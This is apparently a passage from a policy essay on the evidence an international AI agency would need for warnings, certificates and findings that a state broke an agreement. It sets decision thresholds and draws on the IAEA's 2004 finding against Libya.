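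### The evidence each decision needs

How much evidence an agency needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. It should act when the probability that a claim is true exceeds

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

If a false warning does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, a warning is justified when the probability of danger is above about 9 per cent. If wrongly cutting off a country's chip supply does nine times as much harm as letting a real breach go unpunished, the agency needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of the breach. In the earlier example, the distrusted verdict gave a probability of 41 per cent, which would easily justify the warning. The full report from a trusted institute gave 82 per cent, which is still too low for the penalty. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality would raise that figure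 to about 99 per cent.

| Decision | Evidence that would suffice | Most suitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A verdict that names the model and the kind of attack, even if some members distrust the institute | The shareable part of a report, within days |
| Scientific assessment | Scores with the method, preferably from institutes that used different questions | Reports written for release, and the agency's own open tests |
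| Shared standard | Testing methods, and evidence that an open test predicts a classified one | Proxy tests, with a panel to check the comparison |
| Certificate | Scores with the method, the number of failed attempts, and confirmation by someone who has read the full file | A cleared panel, for one version of a model and a limited time |
| Finding that a state broke an agreement | Evidence that the accused can answer and other members can examine, strong enough without the secret file | Inspections, records and open tests, with secret findings only as leads |

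These requirements aren't fixed. Governments would soon ignore an agency that issued a false warning every month, so its warnings would need better evidence. A warning about a nuclear finding may also be useless if it doesn't name the model to restrict. Even the evidence in the table might not be enough for a certificate, given AISI's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. The agency could more safely certify that a developer had completed an agreed test.

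A finding of breach needs the most evidence because it assigns blame as well as reducing a risk, and a mistaken finding could lead states to leave the agreement. If a model seems dangerous enough to need immediate action, the agency could recommend a temporary restriction without declaring a breach. The stricter standard of evidence would then apply only to a later finding of breach.

On 10 March 2004, the IAEA's board found Libya in breach of its agreement with the agency, though possessing the drawings did not violate that agreement. The breach was Libya's failure to report imported nuclear material and what it did with it, and to declare where it had stored and processed the material. Inspectors could visit those places and measure the uranium, and Libya admitted the failures.

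An AI agreement along the same lines could require states to declare large training runs, submit certain models for testing and admit inspectors to data centres. The agency could use a secret finding to decide where to look, but it would prove a breach with records and inspections that every member could examine. If an agreement instead banned models above a certain level of danger, settling any dispute about compliance could depend on the classified test itself.
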